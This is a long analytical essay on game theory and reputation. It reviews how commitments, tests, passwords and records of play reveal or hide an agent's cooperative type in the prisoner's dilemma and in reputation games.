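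In the main example, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Compensation is 4, and arranging an agreement costs 0.05. With these values, everyone in a population of 100 is a proposing cooperator 77% of the time and an open defector 19% of the time. Each of the other two strategies takes over the population 2% of the time.

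The compensation that makes these agreements work also removes the temptation to break them. A player that has committed to a proposing cooperator earns 1 by cooperating and 2 − 4 = −2 by defecting. With these payoffs, keeping the agreement is more profitable whenever compensation exceeds 1. Han and colleagues' formulas imply that proposing cooperators have the advantage over false committers once compensation exceeds about 1.04. Proposals therefore succeed over almost the same range of compensation where a purely selfish player would keep its word, so an observer would learn little about a player's disposition by watching it comply.

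In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues define each strategy by whether a player proposes agreements, only accepts them, or does neither, and by how it acts with and without an agreement. One kind of "acceptor" cooperates under an agreement and defects otherwise. If its partner proposes no agreement, this acceptor looks just like a player that always defects and never commits.

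Such players need not be rare. When the game is played once, they can coexist with proposers that also cooperate only under an agreement. If arranging an agreement uses up a quarter of what each player gains from mutual cooperation, acceptors make up about 14% of this mixed population, according to the model's formula. The share rises to 25% if proposers must take this loss before they know whether the other player will accept. In repeated games with mistakes, another kind of acceptor can take over when apologising reduces its payoff only slightly. It accepts every proposal, defects, and apologises each time, so its willingness to accept is worth very little to its partner.

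Neither model shows how common "committing only" agents might be. Han and colleagues leave out cooperators that refuse to commit, because plain cooperators would outcompete them, and every proposer in the later model also accepts proposals. Accepting a proposal is also a narrow test of whether an agent does what its partner requests, since the partner proposes only cooperation that will benefit them both.

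### Threats that nobody challenges

The pledge to cooperate "as long as you do" also contains a threat. Han and colleagues distinguish promises to help the other player from threats to harm it, and note that a conditional commitment can combine the two. The partner sees the agent keep its promise in every round of mutual cooperation, but sees it carry out its threat only after a defection. If the partner never defects, an agent that would have punished defection and an agent that was bluffing produce the same record. The agent may also be tempted not to punish, because each further round of mutual defection earns it 1 when renewed cooperation could earn it 5.

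Political scientists face this problem when they ask whether military threats deter attacks. Some have argued that there are virtually no solid cases of successful deterrence. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, replies that this work leaves out how states select themselves into disputes. He argues that in disputes that become crises, threats made after an initial challenge tend to fail in the cases where they are most credible.

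A made-up example shows how this could happen. Two defenders each face 100 states that might challenge them, of which 20 are willing to fight and 80 are hoping for an easy gain. The first defender obviously cares a great deal about the territory, so the 80 stay away. The other 20 challenge it, and none backs down when it threatens war. The second defender seems not to care much, so all 100 challenge it, and 40 back down when it unexpectedly threatens war. A historian who studied only the crises would count no successes in 20 for the first defender and 40 in 100 for the second, although the first had deterred 80 challengers before any crisis began.

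Past conduct can still be informative. Some scholars have argued that states judge one another's resolve by present power and interests, not by past actions. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation*, call this contrast misleading because observers may use past actions to work out a state's interests. In an article for War on the Rocks, they add that the sceptics' method of looking for reputations unintentionally made reputations harder to find. They also point out that governments that make concessions to separatist rebels are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm.

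How much an action reveals still depends on who else would have done the same. In *How International Reputation Matters*, LeVeck and Narang (2017) similarly argue that a state's past alliance violations are useful signals of its future reliability only if they separate reliable allies from unreliable ones. If both kinds would have broken an agreement in the same circumstances, the violation reveals nothing about which kind of ally broke it.

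A partner's defiance is also poor evidence that a threat was empty, or even that the partner thought so. In a reply to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, also in War on the Rocks, Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain, who wrote *Cheap Threats*, discusses Saddam Hussein's decisions before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The United States had a perfect record of following through on threats of this kind, and Saddam believed that it would act against him, but he resisted anyway. An observer who concluded from his resistance that the Americans were bluffing would have been wrong.

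## Can the partner find out by testing the agent?

A partner that wonders whether the agent would punish a defection can defect and see how the agent responds. The partner doesn't have to wait for someone to defect by mistake, and it can choose the most informative moves.

Such tests are easiest to plan if the agent is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. In each state, the machine plays a set action, and the partner's action determines which state it enters next. Unconditional cooperation needs only one state. Tit-for-tat needs two, a cooperating state it enters whenever the partner cooperates and a defecting state it enters whenever the partner defects. Grim trigger has the same two states but never leaves the defecting one.

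Edward Moore began the study of experiments on such machines in the 1950s. If two machines with a and b states ever respond differently to the same moves, some sequence of at most a + b − 2 moves will reveal the difference. We can prove this by grouping the states of both machines, putting two states together if no sequence of at most k moves tells them apart. With k = 0 there are two groups, the cooperating states and the defecting ones. If raising k by one splits no group, no later increase will. Since there are only a + b states and we start with two groups, the splitting ends after at most a + b − 2 steps. To tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger, which have two states each, the partner needs the full two moves, a defection and then cooperation.

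### The price of one defection

Suppose the agent has cooperated so far, uses one of these three strategies, and has 21 rounds left to play. The partner defects in the first, cooperates in the second, and watches what the agent does in the second and third. Once the partner knows the agent's strategy, it plays the best reply. For simplicity, we ignore the extra point it could get by defecting in the last round. If both had cooperated throughout, the partner would have earned 21 × 5 = 105 points.

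| Agent's strategy | Agent's first three actions | Partner's total | Compared with 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperation | C, C, C | 6 + 5 + 19 × 6 = 125 | 20 more |
| Tit-for-tat | C, D, C | 6 + 0 + 19 × 5 = 101 | 4 less |
| Grim trigger | C, D, D | 6 + 0 + 19 × 1 = 25 | 80 less |

The partner can't quite achieve all three totals, because it has to choose its third action before it sees the agent's, when it can't yet tell tit-for-tat from grim trigger. If it cooperates, it loses one more point against grim trigger, for a total loss of 81. If it defects, its loss against grim trigger stays at 80, but it provokes tit-for-tat a second time and doubles its loss against tit-for-tat to 8.

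Whether the test is worth making depends mostly on how likely grim trigger is. If all three strategies are equally likely, a partner that cooperates in the third round loses about 22 points on average by testing. If the other two strategies are equally likely, the test is worthwhile only when the probability of grim trigger is below 9%. Postponing the test doesn't help much, because the possible gain shrinks along with the possible loss. With n rounds left after the defection, the partner gains n points against unconditional cooperation and loses about 4n against grim trigger.

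The gain of 20 comes entirely from exploiting an agent that doesn't retaliate. A partner that plans to cooperate anyway earns 5 a round with any of the three agents, so testing would lower its payoff in exchange for information it can't use.

The test also depends on the list of strategies being complete. An agent that overlooks a single defection but punishes two in a row would look like an unconditional cooperator. The partner would then start defecting in the third round and discover its mistake in the fifth.

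Defecting also doesn't show the partner whether the agent resists temptation. To learn that, the partner would have to give the agent a chance to take advantage of it, perhaps by binding itself to cooperate for the next two rounds whatever the agent does. The partner loses nothing if the agent keeps cooperating, and 5 points for each round in which the agent defects. But an agent that thinks further ahead than two rounds might pass the test only because it expects to gain more later.

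### Learning a machine that nobody can restart

A partner without a list of candidates has to build a model of the agent from scratch. *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (Carmel and Markovitch, 1996) describes a learner that infers its opponent's automaton from the opponent's responses in a repeated game and then looks for the best strategy against that model.

The partner can't return to the start of the game to try a different sequence of moves. Rivest and Schapire (1989), in *Inference of Finite Automata Using Homing Sequences*, showed how to learn a machine's structure without such a reset. Their method uses a homing sequence, a series of moves after which the machine's responses reveal which state it has reached, whatever state it started in. For tit-for-tat a single move is enough, since the partner's cooperation always leads to the cooperating state. The algorithm produces a correct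 description of the machine with a probability as close to 1 as the learner likes, and it runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the machine's size. But it needs a teacher who, whenever the learner proposes a wrong model, supplies a sequence of moves on which the model fails.

A repeated game has no teacher to show the partner where its model of the agent is wrong. A failed prediction would do this, but a partner that mistakes an unconditional cooperator for grim trigger, and so never defects, will never make one. *Exactly Learning Automata of Small Cover Time* removes the need for a teacher by assuming that, from any starting state, a fairly short run of random moves will probably take the machine through all its states. Tit-for-tat meets this assumption, because two random moves take it through both of its states with probability 3/4. Grim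 trigger does not, because once it starts defecting, no number of moves will return it to its cooperating state.

*Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) makes the same assumption about agents that randomise, where each state has a probability of cooperating instead of a fixed action. Its algorithm learns to play any game almost optimally against these agents in polynomial time, provided that the partner's moves alone determine the agent's next state. If chance also affects the next state, approximating the best strategy is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even when the partner has a complete description of the agent.

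An agent more complex than a finite automaton can prevent any learner from finding a near-optimal response to it. Fortnow and Whang show in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* that there is a polynomial-time strategy for the prisoner's dilemma against which every computer program earns, on average, at least one point per round less than the best possible strategy would. This is a large shortfall, because payoffs in their version of the game range only from 0 to 4.

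### Reactions that the partner cannot undo

Fortnow and Whang call a strategy "vengeful" if it may punish a player forever for an early move. Grim trigger is a simple example. Gilboa and Samet, whose work they extend, had excluded such strategies by considering only machines that can get from any state to any other. A single strategy does as well in the long run as any alternative against every such machine.

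Fortnow and Whang drop the restriction and give the learner a "grace period", comparing it only with strategies that made the same moves in the early rounds. A partner that defects once against grim trigger and then defects forever meets this standard because it has no better option left, even though it earns 1 point a round when it could have earned 5. The guarantees also concern games that never end or players whose patience approaches the maximum. In those cases the 4 points lost by testing tit-for-tat are negligible, but in a game of 21 rounds they matter.

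The online post *Infra-Bayesian haggling* assumes that the other players' reactions can always be reversed. It proposes an algorithm for a player with a finite list of hypotheses about how the others behave. From the hypotheses that fit what it has seen, the player keeps those that would allow it the highest payoff and picks one of these at random. It plays the best reply to that hypothesis until an observation contradicts it, then chooses again. In the prisoner's dilemma, the hypothesis with the highest payoff is that the other player will tolerate exploitation, so the player begins by defecting. Against grim trigger, this would end cooperation permanently. The post therefore requires every hypothesis to be "resettable", meaning that the player can get back to the initial state from any other state.

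Given that requirement, the post proves that a very patient player will earn at least about as much as any true hypothesis on its list predicts. The outcome is less certain when both players use the algorithm. Both would begin by demanding too much and would lower their demands as their hypotheses failed. The post conjectures that either they come close to an outcome that nobody could improve for one player without harming the other, or one of them gets only what it could have secured against a hostile opponent. The argument is informal, so it does not guarantee that two players who test each other will end up cooperating.

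A test can also end the cooperation the partner hopes to find. Freund and colleagues study a game in which the partner gets 1 if both players sign a contract and 0 otherwise. The partner makes a sacrifice when it declines to sign although the agent is willing. One kind of agent signs only if the partner made a sacrifice a certain number of rounds earlier. Suppose the agent signs if the partner made a sacrifice two or three rounds ago. A partner that alternates between signing and declining can keep this agent signing forever and get 1 every other round. If the partner signs three times in a row, the agent stops signing for good, because the partner can make a new sacrifice only when the agent is willing to sign.

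For agents of this kind, Freund and colleagues' algorithm finds the two shortest delays and earns at least half of the best possible payoff. A partner that knew the other delays could earn more, but Freund and colleagues see no clear way to discover those delays without risking the loss of all the sacrifices that keep the agent cooperating.

### Passwords

Some agents might cooperate only after an unlikely series of moves. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* includes "password hypotheses", under which one player starts cooperating once the other has made a particular sequence of moves, and continues as long as the other cooperates too. These hypotheses help explain how two players could start cooperating by chance, if they finish their passwords at the same moment.

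A test can miss how the agent responds to a password, a particular sequence of moves by the partner. With two actions, there are 2ⁿ possible passwords of n moves, and a partner with no clue may have to try them all. For ten moves, that is 1,024 passwords. Trying them all takes 10,240 rounds if the agent reads the partner's moves in separate blocks of ten. If the agent responds to any ten consecutive moves, the partner can overlap its attempts and finish in 1,033 rounds.

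Fortnow and Whang use a machine of the overlapping kind to prove that learning to play the prisoner's dilemma well can take exponentially many rounds. Whatever order a learner tries moves in, it will fail to enter some n-move password in the first 2ⁿ rounds. Learning is hard here because the agent can reward and punish the learner. In matching pennies, where a player wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent, the opponent can't do this, because a player that predicts its moves correctly always wins. Fortnow and Whang's method for that game needs only a polynomial number of rounds against any finite automaton that doesn't randomise.

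Searching for a password also lowers the partner's payoff. While the agent defects, the partner gets 1 point for defecting and 0 for cooperating, and the search requires it to cooperate about half the time, so it would lose a little over 500 points over the 1,033 rounds. If the password raised its payoff from 1 to 5, it would need about 130 rounds of cooperation to recover the loss. If the search failed, it would have ruled out passwords of up to ten moves, but the agent could still have one of eleven. No finite test can distinguish an agent that always defects from one with a longer password, or an agent that always cooperates from one that would start defecting after some untried sequence.

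If the agent also responds to requests, the partner has many more possible sequences to test. A partner that can make any of nine requests or stay silent, and can cooperate or defect in the same round, has 20 options per round, so three rounds allow 8,000 sequences.

An agent that cooperates readily with an experienced partner may still demand a password from a newcomer who makes a mistake. *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) describes a machine that uses half its states for a cycle of agreed play. If the partner departs from the cycle, the machine punishes it until it enters a randomly chosen password. A newcomer has an even chance of guessing the right action at each step, so with a 20-state machine it will complete the ten-step cycle without a mistake less than once in a thousand tries.

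Mor and colleagues get around this problem by assuming that the agent uses the simplest machine that can sustain the payoffs it is aiming for. They measure simplicity first by the number of states and then by the number of separate blocks of similar states. Fewer than 24Q³ of these simplest machines have Q states, so the partner can check them all in polynomial time. With 100 states, there are fewer than 24 million machines to check, compared with about a quadrillion possible passwords of 50 moves. The assumption is reasonable for an agent that wants its partners to understand what it will do, but an agent with something to hide has good reason to use a more complex machine.

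### What a test does to the agent

Most of these methods assume that the agent follows one fixed rule while the partner experiments. A test produces evidence by changing the agent's state, but it should not change the rule. An agent that learns from experience seems to violate this assumption. We could keep the assumption by treating everything the agent has learned as part of its state, but the agent would then have a huge number of states and might never return to most of them, so the partner could not repeat a test under the same conditions.

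Even an agent with a simple rule can react differently to the same test at different times. Freund and colleagues consider agents that respond to statistics of the whole game so far. Suppose an agent cooperates as long as its partner has defected in no more than 5% of past rounds. If the partner defects for the first time in round 10, the agent defects for the next ten rounds. If the partner waits until round 30, the agent doesn't react. A partner that tests early might give up after a few rounds and conclude that the agent plays grim trigger, while one that tests late might conclude that the agent cooperates unconditionally.

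A test may also change what the agent believes about the partner, because the agent can't tell whether an unprovoked defection is an experiment or an attempt to exploit it. Suppose the agent initially thinks one partner in ten is an exploiter, that exploiters defect in half of all rounds, and that other partners run a test in one round out of twenty. By Bayes' rule, a single defection raises the probability that this partner is an exploiter from 10% to 53%. If the agent then stops cooperating, the partner has learned how it treats someone it distrusts, which may be very different from how it would have treated the partner otherwise.

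The partner could reduce this suspicion by announcing the test beforehand. Rand and Fudenberg found that people tend to respond to the intention behind a defection when they can see it, so an announced test might provoke less retaliation. But the test would show only how the agent responds to a defection it knows is harmless, and the agent could behave well just until the test was over.

An agent may also use the test to influence the partner. Mor and colleagues point out that a player in a repeated game may be playing, learning about its opponent and "training" it at the same time. In their example, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and one accepts a payoff of 0 for a while to teach the other to give way. Similarly, an agent that had never committed to punishing defections might punish a test severely to discourage the next one. Mor and colleagues' results don't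 cover this possibility, because in their model the agent chooses its strategy at the start and only the partner learns.

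## Does conduct towards one partner show how the agent would treat another?

Even if the partner's tests show how the agent would respond to every sequence of moves the partner could make, they show only how the agent treats this one partner. The agent may treat someone else differently because of who they are, whether they can retaliate, or how they have treated others.

Suppose two agents each play grim trigger with a friend it expects to keep meeting. The agents would respond identically to any test their friends ran. Each agent then meets a stranger who has a reputation for cheating and whom it will never meet again. The first agent cooperates and the second defects.

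The second agent's defection is itself hard to interpret, because the stranger differs from the friend in three ways. To find out which difference mattered, an observer would need to see the agent with partners who differ from the friend in only one way:

| Whom the agent defects against | A stranger with a clean record, met often | A friend with a clean record, met for the last time | A friend with a record of cheating, met often |
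|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Partners who cannot retaliate | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Partners who have cheated others | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, used this approach on a website where members ask each other for services free of charge. They created new member profiles that differed only in their history of serving others, and sent requests from them to members around the world. Members were more likely to grant a request if the profile had a history of providing services. Since the profiles were new, the members could not have been repaying a favour to themselves.

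### Judging an agent by its record with others

Someone who has never met the agent must judge it by how it treated others. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin model a very large population in which everyone is in this position. Players meet in random pairs, play the prisoner's dilemma once, and move on to new partners. Before each game, a player sees a random sample of k actions from its partner's past, but not what the partner's opponents did. The player's action can depend only on the number of defections in that sample.

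In Heller and Mohlin's model, a small share of the population are commitment types, who follow one fixed strategy whatever the payoffs. A commitment type might toss a coin in every game, so it need not have bound itself to anything. Everyone else is "normal" and does whatever earns the most in the long run. Heller and Mohlin call an outcome stable if it is the limit of equilibria in populations with fewer and fewer commitment types.

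The results depend on two numbers, g and l, which we get by rescaling the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector then gets 1 + g and a lone cooperator gets −l. So g is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and l is the gain from defecting against a defector. In the game used so far, each gain is 1 point and mutual cooperation is worth 4 points more than mutual defection, so g and l are both 1/4.

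Universal defection is stable in every prisoner's dilemma, since nobody gains by cooperating with players who will defect regardless. If g is greater than l, it is the only stable outcome, however many of a partner's past actions players see. The proof assumes that players don't all behave identically, so a player with more past defections is more likely to defect now. When g exceeds l, a player gains most from defecting against a partner who will probably cooperate, so players have the most reason to defect against those with no past defections. A bad record therefore never brings worse treatment, and a player that always defects does better than one that sometimes cooperates.

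If g is less than l and players see at least two actions, cooperation can be stable too. Normal players cooperate when they see no defections and defect when they see two or more. When they see exactly one, some cooperate and some defect. Heller and Mohlin show that this is essentially the only way to sustain full cooperation in their model. If everyone overlooked a single defection, a player could defect occasionally with little risk that two defections would appear in the same sample. Defections would multiply if everyone punished a single one, because each appears in k later samples on average and would provoke k more.

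Their worked example has g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, and its commitment types toss a fair coin in every game. In equilibrium, one normal player in six defects after seeing a single defection. If a newcomer defects, two later partners will see it on average, each will respond by defecting with probability 1/6, and each such response will cost the newcomer 4 (it gets −3 instead of 1). The total later cost is 2 × 1/6 × 4 = 4/3. What the newcomer gains now depends on the agent's record:

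| Defections in the agent's sample | Chance that the agent is a commitment type | Chance that the agent defects now | Newcomer's gain from defecting now | Newcomer's best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 1 | Cooperate |
| One | 1/3 | 1/6 | 4/3 | Either |
| Two | Almost 1 | 1/2 | 2 | Defect |

With g = 2.3 and l = 1.7, by contrast, defecting gains the agent 2.3 against a partner that is almost certain to cooperate, but only 2 against one that cooperates with probability one half. A newcomer willing to defect against a partner with a bad record would therefore be even more willing to defect against one with a clean record.

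If players see only one action, cooperation also requires g to be less than 1. Some partners will overlook the one defection they see, and a player that always defects gets 1 + g from each of them.

The game used so far, with g equal to l, is a borderline case. The same pattern of punishment and many others can sustain cooperation, because defecting brings the same gain whatever the partner does. But only universal defection is reliably stable against small groups that change their behaviour together. Lowering the lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to −1 would raise l to 1/2 and favour cooperation, while raising the lone defector's payoff from 6 to 7 would raise g to 1/2 and rule out cooperation.

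These results are weaker if players can also take account of their own past and the date. Heller and Mohlin then show only that full cooperation is impossible when g exceeds l, and they conjecture that partial cooperation may still be possible.

A related model reaches a similar conclusion without commitment types. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019), in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, give each player a record that counts the player's defections, including any made or recorded by mistake. Two players cooperate if both have fewer than K defections. If K is too low, mistakes give nearly everyone a bad record, and if it is too high, players with clean records can defect safely for a while. Clark and colleagues find that a suitable K makes cooperation robust only if g is less than l/(1 + l), which is stricter than g being less than l.

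The experimental evidence fits these predictions but is thin. Heller and Mohlin review experiments where g equals l, or where one player decides whether to help another. In these, people who saw three to six of their partner's past actions typically cooperated 50–75% of the time. Heller and Mohlin found only one experiment with unequal g and l, by Gong and Yang (g = 0.8, l = 0.4). Its subjects cooperated only 30–50% of the time, although they saw ten past actions and what the partner had known when taking them. Other differences between the experiments might explain the lower rate.

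Cooperation among strangers depends on payoffs differently from cooperation between regular partners. Theory and experiments suggest that two players who keep meeting cooperate more easily when g and l are both low. Heller and Mohlin predict that strangers cooperate more easily when g is low and l is high. Raising l, the loss from being the only cooperator, should therefore hinder cooperation between regular partners but encourage it among strangers. An observer who watched the agent with a regular partner could easily misjudge how it would respond to that change with strangers.

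### Exploitation or punishment

A defection in the agent's record may mean that it exploited a cooperator or that it punished a defector. In the worked example, normal players defect only in response to defections in their partners' records, yet they commit half of all defections. When a newcomer sees a single defection, the agent is twice as likely to be a normal player that was punishing someone as it is to be a coin-tosser. If the newcomer punishes the agent, it will usually be punishing a player that was itself punishing someone else.

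The ambiguity also discourages punishment. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, point out that if records show only a player's own actions, defecting against a defector must carry the same penalty as defecting against a cooperator. An agent that punishes a defector by defecting therefore damages its reputation as much as if it had defected against a cooperator.

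Researchers who study reputation have proposed different rules for judging such cases. An early rule, image scoring, counts every act of help in a player's favour and every refusal against the player, regardless of who the other player was. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites later work showing that image scoring does not stabilise cooperation when players sometimes fail to help by mistake. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* describes two rules under which defecting against a bad player is good. Cooperating with a bad player is bad under the first rule and good under the second. An agent that refuses to help a known cheat would lose standing under image scoring but gain it under the other two rules.

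To apply the other two rules, an observer needs to know something about the person the agent was dealing with. Clark and colleagues note that eBay gives users no information about how their partner's past partners behaved, while Airbnb lets them look up the feedback their partner left about those people.

### Seeing what past opponents did

It might seem that the newcomer could resolve the ambiguity by also seeing what the agent's opponents did. Heller and Mohlin compare four kinds of observation, assuming in each case that players see at least two past rounds:

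| What players see of each past round | When cooperation can be stable |
|---|---|
| The partner's action | g is less than l (or equal to it, with the weaker stability described above) |
| Only whether both players cooperated | g is less than (l + 1)/2 |
| Both players' actions | g is less than (l + 1)/2 |
| The partner's action, but only if its opponent cooperated | Always |

The condition in the middle rows requires the gain from defecting against a cooperator to be less than half the cooperator's loss. The defector gains g, and the cooperator loses l + 1 because it gets −l instead of 1. In the game used so far, the defector gains 1 and the cooperator loses 5, so the condition holds easily.

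The one-half comes from the amount of punishment needed to deter a defection. Each later punishment lowers the defector's payoff by l + 1, so a defection must provoke at least g/(l + 1) punishments on average. If players see only whether both sides cooperated, the defection also marks the victim's record, and the victim is punished just as often. If g = l = 3, deterrence takes at least 3/4 of a punishment for each marked record, or 1.5 for the two together. Each defection then leads to more than one further defection, and cooperation collapses. If g is less than half of l + 1, a lower rate of punishment can deter defection without setting off this chain reaction.

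When players see both actions, the victim's record shows that it cooperated, but the condition stays the same. An opponent who deserved punishment may have cooperated in the round when the agent punished it, and the newcomer can't tell this from exploitation. With g = l = 3, cooperation requires so much punishment that normal players account for at least three quarters of the defections against cooperators, provided that commitment types rarely defect against players with clean records. These normal players will probably cooperate with the newcomer. A round in which both players defected, however, most likely involved at least one commitment type, so the newcomer has more reason to fear an agent that defected against a defector than one that defected against a cooperator. But cooperation can't last if players respond more harshly to mutual defection, because this removes the incentive to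 treat likely cooperators better than likely defectors.

Seeing the opponent's action can therefore help or hurt cooperation. With g = 0.5 and l = 0.4, it makes cooperation possible where seeing the agent's actions alone would not, but with g = 4 and l = 5, it prevents cooperation that the agent's actions alone would allow. Hiding what the agent did to defectors allows cooperation in both games, because players are more willing to punish a likely defector when doing so poses little risk to their own reputations. But the newcomer still doesn't learn why the agent defected against a cooperator.

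Clark and colleagues reach the more favourable result that records of what a player did and what its partners did to it can support cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, if players live long and the records contain few errors. In their model, both players see both records before they act, so a player in bad standing knows that its partner will punish it and defects too. Justified punishment therefore appears in the record as mutual defection, while exploitation appears as a lone defection. Heller and Mohlin's players sample each other's pasts privately, so a player can't know what its partner has seen and often cooperates while its partner is punishing it.

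More observations of the agent's own actions do much less to resolve the ambiguity. In Heller and Mohlin's model, the same games allow cooperation whether players see two actions or a hundred. Seeing the opponent's action is more useful if it reliably shows whether the opponent deserved punishment. Otherwise, the newcomer would need to know what the agent had seen of the opponent's record.

All of these results also assume that the agent can't choose what the newcomer sees. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) studies players who decide whether to disclose signals about their past actions. This choice reverses the condition on g and l, so robust cooperation is possible when g is greater than l but not when g is less than l. A newcomer that relies on the agent's references should therefore find out whether the agent could leave any out.

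## Does a longer record of play reveal the agent's type?

Suppose every new partner sees all of an agent's past actions. Game theorists use reputation models to study whether a long enough record would then reveal the agent's type. In these models, partners don't know at first whether a patient agent is strategic or a commitment type, and they update their beliefs as they watch it play.

In most of these models, the agent meets a long series of partners, each of whom plays one round and cares only about that round. Such a partner would defect in the prisoner's dilemma even if it were sure that the agent would cooperate, so a reputation for cooperating would be useless there. Mailath (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, uses a game between a firm and its customers instead. The two sides choose at the same time, and the firm's payoff comes first:

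| | Customer buys the high-priced product | Customer buys the low-priced product |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm exerts high effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Firm exerts low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort earns the firm 1 more than high effort, whatever the customer buys. The customer prefers the high-priced product only if she thinks high effort is more likely than low effort. If the firm could commit to high effort, it would earn 2 a round, but in a single round without commitment it earns 1. Customers believe that with probability μ the firm is a commitment type that exerts high effort in every round, and that otherwise it is strategic and does whatever earns it the most over the whole game.

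### How often high effort can surprise the customers

Suppose the firm exerts high effort in every round, and let pₜ be the probability that customers give to high effort just before round t, allowing for both types. The commitment type always exerts high effort, so Bayes' rule divides the probability of that type by pₜ after each round t. After T rounds, that probability has grown from μ to μ/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T).

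A probability can't exceed 1, so the product of the predictions can't fall below μ. If n of the predictions are η or less, the product is at most ηⁿ, so ηⁿ ≥ μ and n is at most ln μ / ln η. With μ = 0.01 and η = 0.9, customers can give high effort a probability of 90% or less in at most 43 rounds, however long the game lasts. Making the commitment type a hundred times less likely raises the limit only to 87.

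This counting argument comes from *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989), and *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives a short version of the proof. The argument shows what a strategic firm could gain by imitating the commitment type. If μ = 0.01 and the firm always exerts high effort, at most six customers can think low effort is at least as likely as high effort. The firm therefore earns 0 in at most six rounds and 2 in all the others. Even if those six rounds come first, its average payoff is at least 2δ⁶, where δ is the value of each round relative to the one before. For δ = 0.99, that is about 1.88.

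The argument limits the number of doubtful rounds but not when they occur. Customers might expect a strategic firm to exert high effort for 1,000 rounds and then stop. Both types would behave identically until then, so the probability customers assign to the commitment type would still be 1% after 1,000 rounds. If the firm exerted high effort once more, that probability would jump to 100%, and customers would be wrong if the firm were a strategic one that had changed its plan.

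### Predicting the action without learning the type

Customers may also never learn the type, because a strategic firm can imitate the commitment type forever. An example by Mailath adds a third type that always exerts low effort. Customers initially assign a probability of 1% to the type that always exerts high effort, 19% to the low-effort type, and 80% to the strategic type. The strategic firm and the customers play a version of grim trigger, in which the firm exerts high effort and customers buy the high-priced product until either side deviates. This is an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2.

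Customers give high effort a probability of 81% in the first round. Once they see it, they can rule out the type that never exerts it, so the probability of the commitment type rises from 1% to 1/81, or about 1.2%. From then on they predict high effort with certainty, so seeing it for another thousand rounds teaches them nothing more about the firm's type.

Imitation can also produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length. Mailath describes work from 1982 by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other mechanically plays tit-for-tat. However small that chance is, strategic players cooperate in the early rounds if the game is long enough.

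A strategic player doesn't have to imitate the commitment type all the time. In *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games*, Li and Pei (2020) work out how often a very patient strategic player will take the commitment type's action. In the firm's game, their formula gives a range from one third of the time to always, with later rounds counting for less. When the firm mixes the two efforts equally, customers are willing to buy the high-priced product and the firm earns 2.5. When it exerts low effort and customers expect this, it earns 1. At the lower limit, the firm spends two thirds of the time in the first situation and one third in the second, so it exerts high effort one third of the time and earns an average of 2, as much as it could secure by constant imitation.

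Li and Pei point out that a subsidy for buying the low-priced product would raise this minimum. If customers got an extra 0.5 for buying it, they would choose the high-priced product only if the chance of high effort were at least 75%, and the minimum would rise from one third to three fifths. More demanding customers can therefore make a strategic firm behave more like the commitment type.

A single lapse rules out the commitment type, but how much a spotless record supports it depends on how often customers expect a strategic firm to lapse. If they expect a strategic firm to lapse in one round out of ten, 44 spotless rounds raise the probability of the commitment type from 1% to 51%. If they expect it never to lapse, the probability stays at 1%.

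### Why noise can reveal the type

So far customers have seen the firm's effort directly. A restaurant's customers usually see only whether the meal was good, and even a careful kitchen sometimes produces a bad one. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) shows that a strategic player can't keep a reputation as a commitment type forever under this kind of noise. In every equilibrium, the probability its partners assign to it being the commitment type converges to zero.

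The result depends on three conditions:

- Every signal can follow every action, so no single bad meal proves low effort.
- A long run of signals reveals how often the player takes each action, if those frequencies stay fixed.
- The partner has only one best reply to the commitment type, and the strategic player would do better against that reply by acting differently.

The restaurant meets the third condition because customers who are sure of high effort buy the high-priced meal, and the kitchen then earns 3 instead of 2 by slacking.

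The proof assumes, for contradiction, that customers remain unsure of the type forever. The two types must then produce the same signals, or customers would learn to tell them apart. Customers therefore expect high effort from both and buy the high-priced meal. But by then their beliefs have settled, so one more bad meal hardly changes them. The strategic kitchen can slack and lose almost nothing, so it does, which contradicts the customers' expectation of high effort.

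Each meal can be weak evidence of the kitchen's type. In a made-up example, a meal is good 90% of the time after high effort and 60% after low effort. Customers think the kitchen is equally likely to be either type and expect a strategic one to slack 5% of the time. One bad meal lowers the probability of the commitment type only from 50% to about 46.5%. If the kitchen kept slacking at this rate, the odds of the commitment type would typically take about 3,800 meals to fall a hundredfold.

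Noise therefore helps reveal the agent's type. When customers can see effort directly, the threat of losing their trust can deter every lapse, and the type stays hidden. Noise makes small lapses profitable, and the two types respond differently to that temptation.

If the commitment type chooses its actions at random, for example by exerting high effort three quarters of the time, the result can hold even if customers see its actions without noise, because each action is only a rough sign of the probabilities behind it. The exception in this game is a type that exerts high effort exactly half the time. Customers are then indifferent between the products, which violates the third condition, and a strategic firm can behave like this type forever without customers learning whether it is strategic or committed.

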